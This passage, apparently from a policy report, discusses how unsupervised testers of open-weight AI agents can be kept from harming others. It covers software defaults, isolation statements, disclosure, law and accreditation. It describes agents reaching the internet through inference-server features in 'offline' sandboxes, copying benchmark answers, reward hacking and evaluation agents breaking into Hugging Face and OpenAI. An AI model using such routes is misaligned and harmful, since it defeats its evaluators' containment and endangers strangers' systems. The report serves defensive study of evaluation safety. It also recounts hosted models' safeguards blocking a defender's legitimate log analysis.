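Internet access can also make a test less informative, as it did in K3's case. It can raise a score by giving the agent real advantages or opportunities to cheat, and only a careful reading of the transcripts can separate the two. In their accounts of the incidents, neither AISI nor Irregular gives scores for the same model with and without access, so the size of the effect that concerns them is unknown.

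AISI's change of practice is a reasonable response because it still allows internet access when a cyber test needs it to be realistic. The institute already applied finer controls in all its other evaluations. Anthropic makes a similar exception for tests that need the internet.

The objection is strongest shortly before a developer publishes a model's weights. If a closed test understates the model's ability, the developer may release a model it would otherwise have held back, and it cannot recall the weights. A run with limited network access may then be worth the risk, if someone is watching and can stop it. Two people comparing how well published models fix bugs have no comparable reason to open the network.

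## How safeguards could reach testers whom no developer supervises

The two people with the rented machine would spend an afternoon on these precautions only if they knew about them and thought them worthwhile, since no developer can require them to. But they use other people's software, may want to publish their results, rent hardware from a company with terms of service, and have to obey the law. Each of these gives somebody a way to influence how they test.

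### Software defaults

A safe default protects people who never read a security guide, so it is probably the best way to reach hobbyists. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* reported that agents in "offline" sandboxes could reach the web through the model's interface. The agents used a working feature that evaluators had overlooked, so this was not an escape, despite the title. The company describes a successful run with a closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and mentions no success with the open-weight Kimi K3, which it also tested. The weakness was in the surrounding software, so it could affect tests of either kind of model.

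Six programs that testers of open-weight models might use now have a remedy, and some had one before the post appeared. Two of the programs, Inspect and Prime Intellect's own verifiers framework, run the tests, and the other four are inference servers.

| Software | What the remedy does | Does it work without any action by the tester? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect 0.3.255 | Blocks web access through the model provider unless the evaluation grants it | Yes |
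| verifiers 0.3.1 | Applies the tester's list of allowed or blocked sites to requests sent through the model's interface | Only once the tester has set a list |
| TensorRT-LLM 1.3.0rc15 | Turns off the fetching of remote content | Yes |
| Dynamo 1.4.0 | Turns off the fetching of remote content | Yes |
| SGLang 0.5.18 | Can limit fetching to listed sites | No |
| vLLM 0.11.0 | Can limit fetching to listed sites | No |

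The last two rows matter most for open-weight models. UK AISI's guide to Inspect lists three ways to run a model locally: Hugging Face's software, vLLM and SGLang. A tester who follows the guide may choose a server where the restriction is opt-in, and would need to know about the problem to turn the restriction on.

Inspect makes up for some of this. Agent programs that run inside the sandbox call the model through a component called the agent bridge. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), the August 9 version stopped agents from using the bridge to make Inspect fetch a web address or read a file on the host. The same version blocked web access through the provider. Since August 21, the bridge has also rejected any request that gives a file's location instead of its contents. If the bridge is the agent's only connection to the inference server, such requests should never reach the server,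 whatever its settings.

Inspect's developers have tightened other defaults. One of Inspect's scorers for mathematical answers could previously execute a model's output as Python on the evaluator's computer, much like the flaw that BenchJack found in AgentBench. A version released on August 11 prevents this. Since October 14, Inspect's Docker sandboxes have not shared host folders that the agent can write to unless the tester chooses an option labelled unsafe. Shared folders were among the weaknesses that attackers exploited in Nguyen's early kits.

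These changes inconvenience some users. A test that adds images by web address during a run now needs an extra step to load them. In late October, UK AISI described stricter file permissions as "deliberate security tightening" and warned that some set-ups would stop saving recordings of human testers' terminal sessions until their sandbox plugins were updated. If a framework with thousands of existing tests makes many such changes at once, people will be tempted to stay on an old version.

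Version numbers can also mislead. Prime Intellect dates TensorRT-LLM's safer default to release candidate 15, and NVIDIA's *TensorRT-LLM v1.3.0rc15* includes a fix that hardens the loading of media from web addresses. But MITRE's *CVE-2026-24234* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, lists media fetching as vulnerable in every version up to release candidate 16. Both accounts could be right if the flaw remained for people who turned fetching back on. Either way, a tester should install a version later than release candidate 16. Dynamo's developers also added protections after changing the default. According to NVIDIA (2026), version 1.5.1 limits the size of remote downloads and requires an explicit setting before the server fetches media through a proxy.

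All of this depends on maintainers responding to reports. In May, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported in *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) that SGLang's maintainers had not replied and that no patch was available. In July, it described six flaws, including ways to run code on the server and steal the model's weights, and again reported no patches and failed attempts at coordination. Prime Intellect says developers have since fixed every vulnerability it disclosed, but CERT/CC's notices may concern different ones.

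Companies that supply sandboxes have chosen different defaults. According to E2B's *Internet access*, its rented sandboxes can reach the internet unless the customer turns off access. Docker's *Policies* describes a setting called Balanced, which blocks traffic by default but permits package managers and sites that host code. Under that setting, K3 could still have copied its answers from GitHub. METR's Hawk starts with the network closed, but a task's files can open it more widely than their writer intended. METR explains that one container with an ordinary network connection gives internet access to all the others in the same sandbox, except any that the files explicitly cut off.

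There is some evidence that testers rely on defaults. Frontier Security answered criticism of its K3 test by saying that it had left Inspect's default settings unchanged. There is less evidence about how well the new defaults work. Prime Intellect's post doesn't report a repeat of its experiment with the fixes in place, and release notes don't show how many people have upgraded. Researchers who want to reproduce a published score have a reason to install the old version that produced it. Testers can also avoid the sandbox. Prime Intellect's documentation for verifiers describes a mode that runs agents as ordinary processes on the tester's own machine. The company recommends this mode only for debugging, but somebody in a hurry could use it for a real test.

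### Isolation statements in papers and leaderboards

People who want recognition for a result usually need a conference, journal or leaderboard to accept it. Any of these could require a short statement of how the agent was isolated. A useful statement would describe the kind of sandbox, the outside addresses the agent could contact, any route through the inference server, and how the testers checked these settings. Singh's paper on DreamBench-SWE covered most of this in a few sentences.

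Some conferences already ask authors related questions. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a checklist, which in 2025 included questions about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse, and about the experimental details that readers need. It had no question about containing an agent during the experiments, and answering "no" to an item was not by itself grounds for rejection. The security conference USENIX Security asks authors to discuss the ethics of their work. Authors would have to address any damage their agent had done to a stranger's computer, but they might not think to mention a risk of damage that never occurred.

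Adding a question to the submission form would take organisers almost no work. Authors would need more time, mainly because some would find that they didn't know what their sandbox could reach, which may be the best reason to ask. But many would see the form only after finishing their experiments, too late to prevent any harm, so the rule would mostly influence people who expected to submit again. Reviewers would also need the configuration file to check the answer, so authors should have to publish it with their code.

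A leaderboard could collect the information automatically. According to Harbor's *Network Policy*, each task in that framework can have open internet access, an allowlist or no network, so a leaderboard that uses Harbor could print the setting beside the score. It would also need to record where the test ran, because some sandbox providers cannot enforce every setting. Vercel, for example, supports allowlists only for tasks with a single container, so a tester who moves a task with several containers there has to choose between full access and none.

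Leaderboard organisers would probably adopt such a rule to protect their scores, since an open network lets agents look up the answers. Outsiders would benefit incidentally. Leaderboards also reach start-ups and hobbyists who would never write a paper. Organisers can go further by running the official test themselves, as in the Kaggle competition for which Nguyen built a kit, though entrants there still did most of their testing on their own. Someone who publishes on a blog, as Suiche did, needs no one's approval.

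### Warnings between evaluators

Evaluators mostly learn about each other's failures from public posts and private messages. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic then notified Irregular, whose other customers had the same problem. Prime Intellect told METR, AISI and several other evaluation organisations about its finding before publishing it, because those organisations test early versions of frontier models with lowered safeguards.

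A hobbyist would have received no such message. Inspect's release notes had only two lines about the change and didn't mention that earlier "offline" results might need rechecking. Unless they followed the company's blog, the people who most needed the warning were therefore less likely than other testers to get it.

Prime Intellect argues that knowledge of such tricks stays with whoever happens to see an agent use one, and calls for "a broad exchange within the community to harden environments quickly". It doesn't propose who would run this exchange or what a report should contain. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) illustrates why a report's contents matter. The company published it before it knew whose agents had attacked it. The disclosure describes how the intruder got in and mentions that the company had extracted technical traces of the attack, but it doesn't list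 any addresses or file names that other evaluators could have searched for in their own logs. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, having made the connection only after they attacked its systems too. Such a list might have shortened the delay, though victims have good reasons to withhold details during an investigation.

Existing public catalogues cover only part of what evaluators would need to report. The catalogue that lists the TensorRT-LLM flaw is for software defects. Prime Intellect points out that reward hacks are not security vulnerabilities in the classic sense, and the agent in its experiment used a feature that works as intended. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone, but its form asks for a link to a published report. The OECD's entry on Kimi K3 also relied on press coverage. A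 hobbyist who notices an agent probing somebody's server and stops it would first have to publish an account, and would have little reason to do so.

One model is aviation, where pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A similar system for agent tests would cost little to run and would reach people who fear embarrassment or a lawsuit. However, the aviation system works partly because pilots have licences they could lose, and an anonymous tester without one may prefer to say nothing.

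### Computer-misuse law and hosts' terms

Criminal law on breaking into computers deals mainly with people who mean to do it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and its provision on reckless damage also requires intentional access. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires prosecutors to show that the person knew the access was unauthorised.

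An agent that was supposed to attack a practice server might break into a real company through a connection the tester believed was closed. The tester would not have intended to enter that company's systems, so a conviction under either law looks unlikely. That would change if the tester noticed the intrusion and let the agent continue. Prosecutors might also argue that someone who gives an agent an open network and tells it to find the answer by any means has accepted the consequences, but a court would have to decide whether that amounts to intention.

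Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which must be carried out in a way designed to avoid harm. A tester with a closed network, a written scope and a record of the run could show this much more easily than one who had deleted the logs.

A victim could also sue for negligence, where intention matters less. The court would decide whether the tester took reasonable care, and published practices such as Anthropic's could help it decide what that means. Negligence law may therefore give those practices some force over people who never agreed to them. A hobbyist would also find it harder now than before the summer of 2026 to argue that nobody expected a test agent to attack strangers. The victim would still have to prove the loss, however, and many courts restrict claims for purely financial damage.

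Any legal action also depends on finding the tester. Hugging Face reported its intrusion to law enforcement without knowing which model had carried it out. OpenAI then came forward, but an individual running tests on a rented machine might not know they had anything to admit.

European rules on general-purpose AI place their duties on developers. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice applies to companies that provide the most capable models and have signed it. It commits them to arrange outside evaluations, but puts no obligation on a person who downloads the weights and runs a test. Fine-tuning the model doesn't usually change this. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, somebody who modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification takes at least about a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a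 tiny fraction of that.

Licences do very little to safeguard testing. DeepSeek R1 came out under the MIT licence and gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, and neither licence sets conditions on testing. In its usage policy for gpt-oss, OpenAI asks people to comply with the law, which they were already required to do.

Hosting companies can do more, since they can close an account. Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, forbids customers from using its machines to violate the security of other people's systems, but permits many kinds of security tests on the customers' own systems. These terms prohibit attacks but don't require precautions against them. A tester can run a capable hacking agent with open network access for months without violating the terms, even though the agent could attack someone else's system at any moment.

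A host could instead offer a type of machine with outbound traffic blocked from the start. The host would have to make it optional, because most customers run products that need the internet, and testers would have to choose it. But hosts are well placed to reach the tests that matter most. A small model can run on a home computer without a host, but few people own the equipment for a model the size of Kimi K3, so those who test the strongest open-weight models will mostly rent machines from a host.

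### Accredited testers or open testing

Because these channels leave gaps, one proposal is to confine hazardous tests to accredited bodies, most obviously tests in which an agent that does not refuse requests tries to break into computers. Supporters can point to the incidents of 2026 as evidence that such tests endanger strangers, and an accredited body would have trained staff, live monitoring and someone accountable for mistakes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already runs a scheme in a related field, called CHECK, under which only approved companies carry out certain security tests on government systems.

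That scheme works because the government controls who may test its systems. Governments have similar leverage over closed models. SC Media reports that the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of Mythos's ability to attack. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can withhold them from an unaccredited tester. A ban on unaccredited testing would have to rely on law, and investigators would need a way to distinguish a hacking test from everything else people do with agents on their own machines. Careful researchers would probably obey the ban, but careless or hostile ones might never hear of it or might ignore it.

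The best-documented harm came from organisations that would have qualified for accreditation. OpenAI, AISI and Irregular all had specialist staff, so a certificate based on reputation or qualifications would not have prevented that harm. Accreditation would have had to impose requirements that these organisations did not meet at the time, such as proof before each run that the network was closed.

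The opposing view is that open testing finds faults that a small group would miss. Prime Intellect's finding, BenchJack's exploits and the attacks on Nguyen's kit all support this. None of this work came from a government institute, and the institutes benefited from at least Prime Intellect's finding. However, Prime Intellect's agent only had to recover a code word from a public repository, and BenchJack aimed to raise benchmark scores. A carefully written rule that applied only to hazardous tests would not have restricted either. Writing such a rule is difficult, because Prime Intellect's experiment also revealed flaws in inference servers that an attacker could have used.

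Supporters of open testing also need to accept that a published fault is useful to attackers until people install the fix. Prime Intellect accepted this in practice when it disclosed the vulnerabilities to developers and warned selected evaluators before publishing. Warning only some evaluators was already a modest form of accreditation, since somebody had to decide who could be trusted.

The other argument for openness is that defenders can need open models, and Hugging Face has become the standard example. After the July intrusion, the company first tried to analyze its log of more than 17,000 events from the attack by sending it to frontier models through commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight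 GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Agents built on the model reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days, and that no attacker data or credentials left its systems.

Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) also credit GLM-5.2 with helping to detect the attack. Hugging Face, however, reports that its existing monitoring, which used an unnamed language model, raised the alarm, and it mentions GLM-5.2 only for the later analysis. The estimate of the time saved is the company's own, and it gives no comparison with another method.

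The episode is strong evidence that defenders can need a model without a provider's filters. It is weaker evidence about who should be allowed to run hazardous tests, because Hugging Face was reading a log, which is neither a test nor an attack. An accreditation rule for hacking tests would not have stopped it, though a separate rule against publishing capable weights might have.

Hugging Face concluded from the case that companies should have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident". Vetting is an evaluation, so every company that took the advice would have to run one or trust somebody else's. Most of the vetting could be quite safe. For example, a company could replay the log of an old attack in a sandbox with no network, without a live target, and check whether the model gets the timeline right.

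Closed models were also a possible solution. Krell of Suzu Labs, an experienced security worker quoted by SC Media, still uses the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 because the safeguards on newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis. Developers of closed models could also approve defenders for less restricted access, as they already do for some evaluators. This would help only defenders who had arranged it before an attack, and they would still have to send their logs to another company.

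Hugging Face concedes that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". *When guardrails go wrong*, which uses the case to criticise such safeguards, accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts. When Hugging Face wrote its disclosure, it thought the attackers might have used a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one, but the agents turned out to be running on closed models in OpenAI's own test.

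With these concessions, the disagreement is mostly about live hacking tests that need outside access or powerful targets. For those tests, offering benefits to accredited teams seems more workable than banning unaccredited ones. Accredited teams could get early warnings, closed models with reduced safeguards, and use of a well-isolated practice network, which would give careful testers of open-weight models a reason to apply. Accreditation would still not reach testers who already have the weights and want none of these benefits.
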